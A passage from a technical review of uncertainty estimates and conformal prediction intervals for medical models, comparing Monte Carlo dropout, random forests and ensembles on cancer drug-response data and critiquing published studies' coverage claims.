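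A bad sigma makes the intervals wider and the coverage uneven. Suppose all patients' errors follow the same bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but a method randomly gives half of them a sigma of 0.5 and the other half 1.5. With many calibration cases, $q$ is about 2.56. The intervals are ±1.28 for patients with the smaller sigma, which gives 80% coverage, and ±3.85 for the others, which gives almost 100%. Overall coverage is 90%, but the average interval is 56% wider than if everyone had the same sigma.

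### Calibration cases that also trained sigma

The guarantee fails if the model that predicts sigma was trained on the calibration cases. Its sigmas then fit those cases' errors better than they will fit the errors of new patients, which makes the calibration scores, and therefore $q$, too small.

In the extreme case, the sigma model memorises each calibration case's absolute residual and gives a new patient the residual of the most similar case. Every calibration score is exactly 1, so $q$ is 1, and the new patient's interval is the prediction plus or minus the similar case's absolute residual. If the two patients' errors come from the same distribution, the new patient's error is the smaller of the two half the time, so the true coverage is 50% instead of the stated 90%.

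Reuse of this kind would produce a result like that of Nolte and colleagues, whose residual forest gave 90% intervals with only 70% coverage. They used about 1,000 calibration cases in each of five random splits, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. They attribute it to a shortage of training data for the forest, but a badly trained sigma should make the intervals less efficient without reducing their coverage. They also say that the calibration cases were held out of training, except to help decide when to stop it. If that was true of the forest too, coverage should be close to 90% according to the proof, and the 70% remains unexplained.

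The safest design uses separate sets of cases for training the predictor, training the sigma model and calibrating the intervals. Monte Carlo dropout and tree variance need only two sets, because they get sigma from the predictor.

### Dropout and forests on 24 datasets

*Reliable Prediction Errors for Deep Neural Networks Using Test-Time Dropout* (Cortés-Ciriano and Bender, 2019) is an early comparison of the two kinds of sigma in drug chemistry. It uses 24 datasets, each with measurements of how strongly several hundred to several thousand molecules inhibit one protein. Cortés-Ciriano and Bender trained networks with three dropout rates and computed sigma from 100 passes per molecule. They also trained forests of 100 trees, used the standard deviation of the trees' predictions as sigma, and calibrated the intervals by cross-validation. They repeated everything on 20 random splits of each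 dataset.

Both methods had close to the stated coverage, and their 80% intervals had similar average widths. However, the dropout sigmas varied less between molecules than the forest sigmas and correlated less strongly with the absolute errors. The forest's interval widths were therefore more informative about individual errors, although the forest also produced more very wide intervals. When Cortés-Ciriano and Bender used the intervals to pick potent molecules, the two methods found similar numbers.

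Their formula also limited how much sigma could affect the interval's width, because they divided each residual by $e^\sigma$ instead of sigma. The interval for a molecule with a sigma of 0.5 was only 1.5 times as wide as the interval for a molecule with a sigma of 0.1. Dividing by sigma would have made it five times as wide.

The evidence for correct coverage has two weaknesses. Cortés-Ciriano and Bender calibrated the dropout intervals on the same validation cases they used to decide when to stop training the network, so the proof does not strictly apply. The effect is probably small, because choosing a stopping point fits the network to those cases much less than training on them would. They also summarise their results by the squared correlation between stated and actual coverage, which was above 0.99, but this correlation would be perfect even if coverage were five percentage points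 too low at every level.

Lenhof, Eckhart and colleagues (2024) later applied conformal prediction to cancer drugs in *Reliable anti-cancer drug sensitivity prediction and prioritization*. They used a random forest to label each cell line as sensitive or resistant to a drug, with separate cell lines for training, calibration and testing. Their method returns both labels when it cannot rule out either one. Recommending a drug only when "sensitive" was the only label returned removed 52% of the ineffective drugs that the forest alone would have recommended, but it usually removed some effective drugs too.

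### Why exact coverage for one patient is impossible

Conditional coverage of 90% requires that, for every set of inputs $x$,

$$P\big(Y \in C(x) \mid X = x\big) \ge 0.9$$

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) prove that no useful method can guarantee, for every possible population, that each patient's interval has a 90% chance of containing the true value. If the inputs vary continuously, so that no two patients match exactly, a method with this guarantee must return an infinitely long interval at least 90% of the time.

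The data can never rule out an exception at this patient's inputs. A method might return an interval of 0.6 to 3.4 for a patient who matches nobody in the data. A second population could be identical except that patients extremely close to this one have responses around 50. If that neighbourhood is small enough, the sample will almost certainly contain nobody from it. The data then look the same in both populations, so the method returns the same interval, which is wrong for this patient in the second population. The 50 could have been any number, so only an interval containing every number would be safe.

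The proof does not apply when patients share exactly the same inputs. If a model used only sex and tumour stage, a hospital could calibrate it separately for each combination. But no two tumours are likely to match on all 2,089 gene activities. Researchers usually assume instead that similar patients have similar distributions of outcomes, which rules out the imaginary population. This assumption is often reasonable, but a patient's interval then depends on it, and it can't be fully checked from the data.

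A weaker goal is 90% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients. Intervals with 99% overall coverage achieve this. They miss 1% of patients, so even if all the misses fall in a subgroup containing 10% of patients, its coverage is still 90%. Barber and colleagues proved that no method with such a guarantee can do substantially better. If errors follow the same bell curve in all patients, 99% intervals are 57% wider than 90% intervals. Protecting every subgroup that makes up at least 1% of patients takes 99.9% intervals, which are twice as wide as 90% intervals.

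Marginal coverage limits how many patients can have very poor coverage. With 90% marginal coverage, at most 20% of patients can have coverage below 50%, because a larger group would by itself push the overall miss rate above 10%. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, derives this and related limits without assumptions about the population. These limits do not identify which patients have poor coverage.

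### Coverage within chosen groups

Calibrating separately within each group guarantees coverage for that group, because the rank argument then applies within it. Vovk gives the example of a method with a 5% error rate overall that is wrong for 10% of men and no women. Separate calibration would give both sexes an error rate of at most 5%. The groups can be tumour types, hospitals or age bands, but someone has to define them without looking at the calibration errors.

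Guaranteeing coverage within each group requires enough calibration cases from every group. If a tumour type makes up 1% of patients, the whole calibration set needs about 9,900 cases to include 99 of that type. With only eight cases of a rare type, its 90% interval is infinitely long. Groups can also be defined by the outcome. Lenhof and colleagues include a version that guarantees coverage separately for truly sensitive and truly resistant cell lines, which is useful because these two classes are often very unequal in size.

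Patients usually belong to several groups, such as women, smokers and people over 70. Barber and colleagues give each patient the widest interval that any of that patient's groups requires. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) also allows overlapping groups, and bounds how far each group's coverage can be from the target. This bound grows with the number of groups and the group's rarity. If a group is half as common, keeping the same bound takes about four times as many calibration cases.

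Barber and colleagues show that defining the groups as all possible neighbourhoods of similar patients fails when there are many inputs. If similarity means distance across 2,089 gene activities, a slightly stronger form of the guarantee is no easier to achieve than coverage in every subgroup unless there are more than 1,044 cases. The GDSC screen has at most 924 cell lines for any single drug.

Several other methods adapt the intervals to the patient:

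- **Quantile methods** start from an interval that already varies between patients, such as the 5th to 95th percentile of a quantile forest. The calibration score is the distance by which the true value falls outside this interval, or a negative distance if it falls inside. If the forest's interval is 0.5 to 3.5 and the 90th smallest of 99 scores is 0.2, the final interval is 0.3 to 3.7. The guarantee is still only marginal.
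- **Local weighting** gives more influence to calibration cases near the patient. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) describes a version with guaranteed coverage for patients drawn from a small region around one chosen point. Each new point requires a new calculation and has its own guarantee.
- **Flexible thresholds** replace the single number $q$ with a function of the patient's inputs. In *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023), the user chooses a family of functions, for example all weighted sums of age and tumour type, and the coverage holds for any change in the patient mix that the family can describe. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that the right family is usually unknown and that the resulting prediction sets can be large enough to reduce their usefulness.

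It is hard to show that adaptive intervals even out coverage in practice. Colombo compared plain, normalised, quantile and locally weighted intervals at a 95% target. On a dataset of aircraft-wing noise, the quantile intervals were 48% wider than the plain ones, but their coverage varied slightly more between cases, with an estimated variance of 0.015 against 0.013. The normalised intervals were about as wide as the plain ones and had a variance of 0.012.

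These differences are too small to favour any method. Colombo estimated each case's coverage from its nearest neighbours, only about five for a sample of 200. Even if every case had exactly 95% coverage, estimates from five neighbours would have a variance of about 0.0095 by chance.

### Does a patient have one true risk?

Even exact conditional coverage would average over differences between patients that the model does not measure. Suppose a method has 90% coverage among tumours with the same gene activity, and half of these tumours carry a mutation that the model ignores. Coverage could be 81% with the mutation and 99% without it. Adding the mutation to the inputs would reveal this gap, but the tumours within each group would still differ in other ways. If the inputs were detailed enough to determine the outcome, the interval would either contain the true value or not, so coverage could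 only be 0% or 100%.

This is the reference-class problem, which Barreñada and colleagues raise for risk estimates. Researchers can't avoid it by putting a guaranteed interval around the risk itself. A risk is the average of a yes-or-no outcome among people with the same inputs, and *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites proofs that inference about such averages has similar limits.

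Equally accurate models can also disagree about the same patient, as the ovarian-tumour models did. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) retrained several kinds of model 100 times on different samples of simulated patients. With 500 training cases, logistic regression and a two-layer neural network were about equally accurate (73.4% and 73.0%). But for patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%, the middle 95% of the estimates spanned 26 percentage points for logistic regression and 49 for the network. With 5,000 training cases, the spans were 8 and 15 points.

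Changing only the network's random seed, with the same 500 training cases, still moved the estimates over a range of 14 points. Here that is little more than a quarter of the effect of new training data, although Miller and Blume call the two effects comparable. A patient's estimated risk therefore depends partly on the seed, which has nothing to do with the patient.

Such differences matter most near a treatment threshold. In real data on deaths within 30 days of a heart attack, Miller and Blume found that the networks' estimates varied most for high-risk patients. The threshold was only about 7%, so much of this variation would not have changed the decision.

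*Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) found that individual risk estimates were often considerably unstable, which led to poor calibration in new data. The paper recommends that researchers check for instability whenever they develop a model.

Not all disagreement between models is arbitrary. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* found that the choice of model could change whether 3.8 million people in England were classed as needing statins. Most of this disagreement came from whether the models allowed for changes in heart disease rates over time. Researchers can check which models handle that trend correctly, although the usual performance measures did not reveal the problem.

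Conformal prediction with two different models can give the same patient intervals that do not overlap, even if both models have 90% marginal coverage. At least one interval must then be wrong, so this can happen for at most 20% of patients, but the coverage guarantee gives no way to tell which model to believe. Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence*, call guarantees for specific individuals the field's ultimate goal and say that a general solution remains elusive. The reference-class problem suggests that this goal is not well defined until someone chooses which facts about the patient to consider.

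Barreñada and colleagues nevertheless argue that a model can be worth using if decisions based on it improve outcomes across the population. Marginal coverage is similarly useful because a hospital can use it to plan for how often its intervals will be wrong, even though the hospital cannot promise any one patient that their interval has a 10% chance of being wrong.

### When new patients differ from the calibration cases

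All of these guarantees depend on the new patients being exchangeable with the calibration cases, at least within their group. If errors at a new hospital follow a bell curve but spread 1.5 times as widely, 90% intervals from the old hospital cover only 73% of outcomes there. A normalised interval can adapt if sigma rises in proportion to the errors, but this is not guaranteed.

Reweighting can restore marginal coverage when only the mix of patients has changed. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* weights each calibration case by how common such patients are in the new population relative to the calibration set. Suppose 80 of 100 calibration cases have an easily predicted tumour type and 20 have a difficult one, while the new hospital sees equal numbers of both. Each easy case gets a weight of 0.625 and each difficult case a weight of 2.5. The interval width then comes from the weighted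 residuals, so the difficult cases influence it more. The 100 weighted cases are only about as informative as 64 unweighted ones.

This correction makes strong assumptions, starting with the weights being right. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) notes that earlier methods either treat the weights as known or make assumptions about the estimates. The weights are easy to estimate for two tumour types but very hard to estimate for 2,089 gene activities. The calibration set must also include every kind of patient that the new hospital sees, because no weight can make up for a tumour type with no cases.

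The third assumption is that patients with the same inputs have the same distribution of outcomes in both places. This is doubtful for drug response, because screens with different protocols can give different results for identical cells. The difference between cells in a dish and tumours in patients is much larger, and reweighting the cell lines cannot correct for it.

For data that change in arbitrary, unknown ways, *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points to online methods, which guarantee only average coverage over a long sequence of cases. They widen the intervals after a miss and narrow them slightly after a success. Successes among later patients can therefore offset a run of misses among patients with a new tumour type. These methods also require each outcome soon after the prediction, but the outcome of a cancer treatment may not be known for months or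 years.

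## How well do the estimates work in cancer drug-response prediction?

In cancer drug-response prediction, larger uncertainty estimates tend to go with larger errors, but the correlation is moderate at best. The correlation between Monte Carlo dropout's uncertainty estimates and the errors was 0.34 in one comparison and 0.14 in another. Random forests reached 0.30 in both, using a residual model in one and tree variance in the other. Dropout's raw standard deviations were far too small for the actual errors, while tree variance was too small in one drug screen and about right in another. Conformal prediction can correct the average coverage, but the corrected intervals often span half the range of responses or more. Almost all of this evidence comes from cell lines.

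### How accurate the predictions are

The intervals are wide mainly because the predictions are weak. Bernett and colleagues tested models by holding back random pairs of drugs and cell lines, whole cell lines, whole tissues or whole drugs. Models look best when tested on random pairs. One neural network's predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.91 across all pairs, but at only 0.56 within single drugs. Much of the 0.91 came from distinguishing potent drugs from weak ones, which requires no information about the tumour.

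Testing on cell lines that were entirely held out of training comes closest to predicting for a new patient. No model beat a tuned random forest on this test, and the forest explained only 19% of the variation that remained after subtracting average effects. For unseen tissues, every model explained less than 8% of that remaining variation. For unseen drugs, the models explained almost none of the variation in response.

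If a model explains 19% of the variance in drug response, the standard deviation of its errors is only 10% smaller than that of the responses themselves. A good uncertainty estimate can identify the more reliable predictions, but it cannot make the typical interval much narrower than the drug's usual range of responses.

Many published results are also too optimistic. *Tissue-aware elastic net decomposition reveals shared and lineage-specific drug response biomarkers* (2026) cites an audit that confirmed data leakage in 23 of 32 drug-response methods, meaning that information from the test cases had influenced training. Leakage includes using test cases to decide when to stop training, and splitting the data by drug and cell-line pair while claiming to predict for new cell lines. It makes test errors artificially small, so an uncertainty estimate that matches those errors will be too small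 for a new tumour.

### Dropout against a residual forest

Nolte and colleagues compared dropout and a residual forest directly. They used 10,838 results from the Cancer Cell Line Encyclopedia, covering 24 drugs and 504 cell lines. Their models predicted the AUC from 1,101 gene activities and 1,072 chemical properties of the drug. The AUC ran from 0 to 8, with most values below 4. They randomly assigned 80% of the results to training, 10% to calibration and 10% to testing, and averaged their findings over five such splits.

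The same seven-layer network made the predictions for both methods. The deep regression forest made its own, which were about as accurate. It explained 84% of the variation in response, compared with 85% for the network. Each method's sigma then set the widths of normalised conformal intervals. The table gives the correlation between sigma and absolute error, and the coverage and average width of the intervals at each target.

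| Source of sigma | Correlation | 70% target | 80% target | 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.34 | 71%, 1.48 wide | 81%, 1.89 wide | 91%, 2.64 wide |
| Residual forest | 0.30 | 64%, 0.92 wide | 67%, 0.98 wide | 70%, 1.06 wide |
| Deep regression forest | 0.38 | 73%, 1.16 wide | 82%, 1.38 wide | 92%, 1.81 wide |

The correlations are weak evidence that dropout ranks errors better than a residual forest does, because they are close together and Nolte and colleagues do not report how much each varied between splits. The deep regression forest's advantage is clearer in its intervals, which at the 90% target were 31% narrower than dropout's and covered slightly more of the true values. Adding the disagreement between its trees to sigma made almost no difference.

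The residual forest's correlation was almost as high as dropout's, but its 90% intervals missed 30% of the true values when they should have missed about 10%. Someone who checked only the correlation would not have noticed that the intervals were too narrow.

### Why the residual forest's intervals were too narrow

A shortage of training data should not reduce coverage, though Nolte and colleagues give it as the explanation. A more likely cause is that they trained the forest on the errors of the calibration cases. This is an inference, because they do not say which cases trained the forest, but the interval widths support it.

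The 90% intervals were only 15% wider than the 70% intervals. If the errors were bell-shaped and the intervals well calibrated, the difference would be about 59%. For the deep regression forest it was 56%, and for dropout it was 78%.

Reusing the calibration cases would produce this pattern. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so that the average absolute error is 0.8, and suppose the forest has one case per leaf and has learned nothing useful about which cases are harder. About 63% of its trees then return a calibration case's own error:

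1. A calibration case at the 70th percentile has an absolute error of 1.04. The forest gives it a sigma of 0.63 × 1.04 + 0.37 × 0.8 = 0.95, so its score is 1.04 / 0.95 = 1.09.
2. A case at the 90th percentile has an absolute error of 1.64. Its sigma is 1.33 and its score is 1.23, only 13% higher.
3. A new case gets a sigma of about 0.8, because the forest has never seen its error. The 70% interval is ±0.87 and the 90% interval is ±0.98.
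4. These intervals contain 62% and 68% of new outcomes.

The same calculation gives 65% coverage at the 80% target. Nolte and colleagues observed 64%, 67% and 70%, which is close for such a simple model. If this explanation is right, the low coverage is not evidence against residual forests that have their own training cases. The correlation of 0.30 would still be valid, because it comes from test cases that were not used to train the forest.

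Using the calibration cases to decide when to stop training the networks probably had little effect, because the other methods' coverage was close to the target.

### Coverage of strong and weak responses

Nolte and colleagues also calculated coverage separately for measured responses up to 2, between 2 and 4, and above 4. At the 70% target, dropout's intervals covered 66%, 85% and 93% of the responses in these groups. At the 90% target, they covered 90%, 93% and 98%. The intervals for strong responses were therefore wider than necessary.

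This fits dropout's tendency to produce a larger sigma when the output is larger. Nolte and colleagues placed dropout after every hidden layer, including the one just before the output, where this effect should be strongest. They did not test this explanation. Comparing sigma with the prediction would show how much of the 0.34 correlation comes from output size.

The deep regression forest had the opposite pattern, with coverage of 94%, 87% and 85% at the 90% target. Nolte and colleagues use these figures as a proxy for conditional coverage, which is coverage among patients with the same inputs. But the figures group patients by their true outcomes, which makes the coverage of even ideal intervals look uneven, because the patients with extreme outcomes include many whose responses were far from what their inputs suggested.

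Suppose a model explains 85% of the variation in response, and its errors follow the same bell curve for every set of inputs. Its 90% intervals have perfect conditional coverage, yet they contain 93% of outcomes close to the average, 82% of those two standard deviations above it, and 70% of those three standard deviations above it. The deep regression forest's lower coverage of strong responses is therefore not necessarily a fault. Equal coverage in all three groups would have required intervals too wide for some patients with high predicted responses.

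Even by this measure, the forest was not always better than dropout. At the 70% target, its coverage differed from the target by an average of 2 percentage points across the three groups, compared with 14 for dropout. At the 90% target, the average difference was 4.0 points for the forest and 3.5 for dropout. Grouping the test cases by predicted response would give a fairer comparison.

A larger limitation is that the random splits put results from the same cell lines in both the training and test sets. Each cell line had results for about 21 drugs on average, so the models had usually trained on about 16 other results from the same cell line. The study therefore tests predictions for a tumour that a laboratory has already exposed to many drugs. A new patient's tumour would normally have no such results, and the conformal guarantee would not apply to it.

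### Seven methods on unseen cell lines

Iversen and colleagues tested seven methods on cell lines left entirely out of training. They divided the 924 cell lines into five groups and used each group once to test models trained on the other four. The models predicted the logarithm of the IC50 for 367 drugs, scaled so that its standard deviation across all pairs of cell lines and drugs was 1.

The dropout network used ten passes, and the random forest used the variance across its trees. A Gaussian network outputs a prediction and the variance of its error, and the ensemble combines ten such networks. The ensemble's variance is the average of the ten networks' variances plus the variance of their predictions, so it covers both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The quantile network predicts the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the response. The evidential network's four outputs describe the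 uncertainty about both the mean and the variance. Bayesian ridge regression is a linear model with a probability distribution over its weights.

In the table, ranking skill rates each method's removal curve on a scale where random removal scores 0 and removal in order of the actual errors scores 1. Even a perfect sigma would score below 1. The miscalibration area is 0 if coverage is right at every level. The last two columns give the mean squared error for all predictions and for the 10% with the smallest sigmas.

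| Method | Correlation with error | Ranking skill | Miscalibration area | Error, all | Error, most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.255 | 0.192 |
| Random forest | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.220 | 0.105 |
| Quantile network | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.250 | 0.108 |
| Gaussian network | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.237 | 0.077 |
| Gaussian ensemble | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.235 | 0.084 |
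| Evidential network | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.255 | 0.089 |
| Bayesian ridge | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.613 | 0.597 |

Keeping only the most confident tenth of predictions reduced the ensemble's mean squared error by 64%, the random forest's by 52% and dropout's by 25%. Dropout and the quantile network were about equally accurate overall, but in the most confident tenth, the quantile network's error was 44% lower than dropout's. The difference must come from their uncertainty estimates, because those determine which predictions to keep.

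The miscalibration areas show roughly how far off each method's sigmas were, if prediction errors follow a bell curve and all of a method's sigmas are wrong by the same factor. Dropout's area of 0.34 would mean that its sigmas were about a quarter of the right size, so its 90% intervals would contain only about a third of the true values. The forest's area of 0.10 would mean that its sigmas were about 27% too small and that its 90% intervals contained about 77% of the true values. The ensemble's sigmas would be off by only about 6%.

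Dropout's poor calibration is unsurprising. Iversen and colleagues trained the dropout network on squared error alone and calculated sigma only from the spread of its outputs, so sigma left out measurement noise.

Using only 10 passes also adds random error to each sigma, which lowers the correlation, but probably not by enough to explain dropout's poor result. If the underlying dropout sigmas vary by at least 30% around their mean, an unlimited number of passes would raise the correlation from 0.14 to at most about 0.18.

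It is not clear why dropout did so much better in Nolte and colleagues' study. The random splits may have helped, and so may the choice of target. If errors grow with the AUC, a sigma that grows with the output will correlate with them. The scaled logarithm of the IC50 is centred on zero, and a large value in either direction does not necessarily mean a large error.

The results for random forests also depended on the dataset. Iversen and colleagues repeated the comparison on a second screen of 823 cell lines and 466 drugs. The ensemble again ranked errors best, but tree variance was now well calibrated, with a miscalibration area of about 0.01. Leaf size may explain the change, because tree variance includes more of the noise when leaves are small. A laboratory would therefore need to check the calibration of tree variance on its own data.

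None of these tests involved a residual forest. Its correlation of 0.30 in the random-split study could be lower for unseen cell lines.

### How much of the correlation comes from the drug?

The correlations in Iversen and colleagues' table pool all the drugs, and some drugs are much harder to predict than others. For the ensemble, the median drug had a mean squared error of 0.197, and the standard deviation between drugs was 0.141. If errors are roughly bell-shaped within each drug, a sigma based only on each drug's typical error would have a correlation of about 0.3 with the absolute errors. That is close to the ensemble's 0.35, even though such a sigma would be the same for every patient taking the same drug.

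This estimate means that the pooled correlation cannot show how much information the ensemble's sigma contains about tumours. It does not prove that sigma contains little, and measuring the amount would take a separate correlation for each drug.

Other results suggest that sigma does depend on the tumour. The ensemble's uncertainty was highest for leukaemias and lymphomas, even though the training data included many of them. It was also unusually high for skin cancers treated with drugs that target the ERK-MAPK pathway, a chain of signals that controls cell growth. Many melanomas have mutations in this pathway, such as in the gene *BRAF*, and different mutations can lead to different responses. The models' only inputs were gene activities, so adding mutations might reduce this uncertainty.

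Iversen and colleagues also checked which genes affected the single Gaussian network's two outputs, the predicted response and the predicted uncertainty (sigma). The gene *TRPM5* had little effect on the predicted response but a strong effect on sigma, so sigma was not just a rescaled copy of the prediction. This does not show that *TRPM5* makes responses unpredictable, because its activity may only indicate the type of tumour.

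Iversen and colleagues also tested whether sigma could help choose which drugs to measure. For each of 920 unseen cell lines, they added measurements for 60 drugs and trained the Gaussian network further. Choosing the 60 drugs with the largest sigmas gave a mean squared error of 0.216 across all drugs, compared with 0.224 for a random choice. But most of the benefit came from drugs that one of the two strategies had measured. On drugs that neither had measured, the errors were 0.183 and 0.184. Sigma helped find predictions that needed correcting, but choosing drugs by sigma rather than at random barely improved the other predictions.

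### What withholding uncertain predictions loses

Keeping only the confident predictions reduced error by 64%, but Iversen and colleagues warn that this may preferentially exclude the tumours most sensitive to a drug. The remaining predictions would be more accurate but less useful, because many of them would be confident predictions that a drug will not work.

Studies of conformal prediction show a similar trade-off. Lenhof and colleagues trained a separate random forest for each drug and aimed for 90% coverage. Averaged over 32 drugs, the forests' intervals and label sets came close to that target. For sensitive cell lines, the intervals contained the true response only 86% of the time. With one threshold for both labels, the sets contained the correct label for only about 73% of these cell lines. Separate thresholds for sensitive and resistant cell lines raised this to 85%. Lenhof and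 colleagues attribute the remaining shortfall to the small number of sensitive cell lines.

Without conformal prediction, the forests correctly labelled 56% of sensitive cell lines and wrongly labelled 13% of resistant ones as sensitive. Conformal prediction reduced these figures to 43% and 7% with a single threshold, and to 48% and 9% with separate thresholds. In the other cases, it usually returned both labels or neither, leaving the cell line unclassified.

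Rolli and colleagues found much the same with a newer forest for 25 drugs. They used 152 cell lines for calibration and another 152 for testing, and trained none of the models on either set. The single threshold removed almost 40% of the false labels and about 25% of the correct ones. Separate thresholds removed about 65% of the false labels and 30% of the correct ones.

The downside is clearer when the goal is to list effective drugs for one tumour. The table shows the share of recommended drugs that were effective for a typical cell line, and how often the list included the most effective drug.

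| Study and method | Recommended drugs that were effective | Most effective drug on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Lenhof and colleagues, forest alone | 76% | 90% |
| Lenhof and colleagues, single threshold | 92% | 75% |
| Lenhof and colleagues, separate thresholds | 84% | 56% |
| Rolli and colleagues, forest alone | 83% | 93% |
| Rolli and colleagues, single threshold | 94% | 80% |
| Rolli and colleagues, separate thresholds | 84% | 40% |

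The single threshold made the lists more reliable but dropped the best drug for some tumours. In Rolli and colleagues' study, separate thresholds produced less reliable lists than the single threshold and dropped the best drug for more tumours, even though they come with a stronger guarantee. The guarantee is only that the set of labels will contain the correct one, which a set with both labels always does, so an effective drug can still be dropped from the list.

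Most of the intervals for the size of the response were too wide to be of much use. In Lenhof and colleagues' study, the average 90% interval spanned about half the range of IC50 values in the training data. Both groups also predicted the share of cancer cells that survive at the highest drug concentration normally reached in a patient's blood. On this scale from 0 to 1, Rolli and colleagues' 90% intervals had an average width of 0.63. An interval of that width might run from 0.2 to 0.83, so the drug could kill most of the cells or spare most of them.

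Both groups tried ranking drugs by the upper end of the interval, which they treated as the worst likely outcome. In Lenhof and colleagues' study, this ranking was slightly less accurate than ranking by the ordinary predictions. Its rank correlation with the true responses was 0.75, compared with 0.82.

### Drugs with unfamiliar structures

Bisht and Agarwal (2026), in *The Metric Picks the Winner*, studied unfamiliar drugs instead of unfamiliar tumours. They predicted how 14,026 compounds change the activity of 12,995 genes in a single leukaemia cell line. They split the data so that no test compound shared its core chemical structure with a training compound. Their uncertainty estimates came from an ensemble of neural networks that also predict their own variance, so the study does not test Monte Carlo dropout or random forests.

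Across 42 million pairs of genes and compounds, the correlation between sigma and absolute error was 0.33. About 60% of errors were smaller than one sigma and 89% were smaller than two, compared with the 68% and 95% expected from a bell curve. Bisht and Agarwal then multiplied every sigma by 1.17, a factor they estimated from two-thirds of the data. In the remaining third, this raised the shares of errors within one and two sigma to 68.0% and 93.8%.

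Multiplying every sigma by 1.17 corrected the average coverage, but it probably did not make every sigma right. Bisht and Agarwal divided the predictions into ten groups by sigma. In the group with the smallest sigmas, the typical sigma was 0.12 and the average absolute error was 0.15. After multiplication by 1.17, that sigma would imply an average error of only 0.11 under a bell curve, so these predictions would still be overconfident. In the group with the largest sigmas, the implied average error would be 0.48, while the actual average was 0.43, so those predictions would be slightly underconfident.

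The correlation also pools all the genes. Some genes probably have noisier measurements than others, so the correlation of 0.33 could arise because sigma is higher for noisy genes, even if it isn't higher for compounds with unreliable predictions. Bisht and Agarwal suggest using sigma to decide which compounds to trust, but supporting that use would require comparing errors between whole compounds. They predicted gene activity, so the result does not show that the method would work for tumour sensitivity to new drugs.

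### Changes in the data

Iversen and colleagues also tested whether sigma rises when the inputs change, first by adding artificial shifts of increasing size to the test data. The epistemic part of the ensemble's uncertainty and the uncertainty from Bayesian ridge regression responded most to small shifts, and dropout responded similarly but more weakly. Tree variance stayed almost constant until the shift exceeded 0.4, then rose suddenly, probably because a small change in gene activity often leaves a tumour on the same side of each tree's thresholds. The uncertainties from the single Gaussian network and the quantile network responded much less.

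Bayesian ridge regression was one of the best methods for detecting artificial shifts, although its sigma was almost useless for ranking ordinary errors. Dropout was also more useful for detecting these shifts than one would expect from its correlation of 0.14.

For more realistic tests, Iversen and colleagues trained models on one drug screen and applied them to other data. They measured how well sigma detected the new data by the probability that a randomly chosen case from it has a larger sigma than one from the original screen. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

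This probability was only about 0.6 when gene activity in the new cell lines was measured in the same way as in the training data. The signal was strongest when gene activity was measured with a different technology, a change that every method except the single Gaussian network detected. A hospital can therefore use sigma to detect a change of equipment, but sigma may miss a subtler difference between groups of tumours.

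Rolli and colleagues measured unfamiliarity directly, with a score that compares a new cell line's average distance from the training cases in the same leaves with the average distance between those training cases. A positive score means that the new cell line is farther from the training cases than they are from each other, on average. When the score was negative, the forest always gave a single label at the 90% level. Higher scores tended to go with larger errors and uncertain labels, but some cell lines that fitted poorly also received certain labels. All the cell lines came from the same screen, so this was a mild test of unfamiliarity.

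### From cell lines to patients

The closest test to real patients used 476 samples from people with acute myeloid leukaemia. Iversen and colleagues used models trained on cell lines to predict how the patients' cells had responded to 80 drugs in a laboratory. Every method gave these samples larger uncertainties than the cell lines, and the prediction errors were also larger.

The increase in uncertainty is encouraging, but it does not show that the models responded to the difference between patient samples and cell lines. Some of it may have come from the type of cancer, since leukaemias and lymphomas already had the largest uncertainties among ordinary cell lines in Iversen and colleagues' other experiments. Comparing the patient samples only with leukaemia cell lines would separate the two explanations.

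The increase in sigma may also be too small. If errors doubled in patient samples while sigma rose by only 20%, intervals that covered 90% of cell-line results would cover about 68% of patient results, and detection scores would not show the problem.

The predictions themselves also transfer poorly. Bernett and colleagues trained models on one cell-line screen and tested them on other screens, leukaemia cells from patients, and human breast tumours grown in mice. Accuracy fell considerably on the other screens and further on the leukaemia and breast tumour samples. Some models still did better on the breast tumours than a baseline of average effects.

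Bernett and colleagues point out that even accurate predictions of cell survival would not be enough to choose a treatment. IC50 values are not comparable between drugs that work at different doses, and they do not measure harm to healthy tissue. When Lenhof and colleagues ranked drugs for one cell line by IC50, six of the top eight would have required concentrations that are not feasible in patients. A perfectly calibrated interval for the IC50 would not have exposed this problem, because it describes uncertainty about the laboratory result rather than the effect of treatment.

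## How well do they find errors in other medical tasks and in unfamiliar patients?

In most of the medical studies outside drug response, Monte Carlo dropout gives wrong predictions a higher average uncertainty than right ones. The difference is large for some tasks, such as outlining brain tumours, but in a study of cough recordings wrong predictions had lower uncertainty. The results also depend on whether the researchers ranked points within a scan, whole images or patients. Nearly all of this evidence concerns dropout, because few researchers have tested random-forest uncertainty on patient records.

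### From voxels to patients

A CT or MRI scan is made up of voxels, the three-dimensional version of pixels. Many imaging models make a prediction for each voxel, so a test on 100 patients can produce millions of errors and sigmas.

Before radiotherapy, planners work out how much radiation each part of the body will receive. A model can predict this from the scan and from outlines of the tumour and nearby organs. Nguyen, Sadeghnejad Barkousaraie and colleagues (2020), in *A comparison of Monte Carlo dropout and bootstrap aggregation*, trained networks on 200 patients with head and neck cancer and tested them on 100 others (about 14 million voxels). They compared dropout in one network with bagging, which used 24 networks, each trained on a random 160 of the 200 patients. Tan, Wang and McBeth (2024), in *Deep Evidential Learning for Radiotherapy Dose Prediction*, used the same patients to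 compare dropout with five separately trained networks and with an evidential network, which outputs its own uncertainty.

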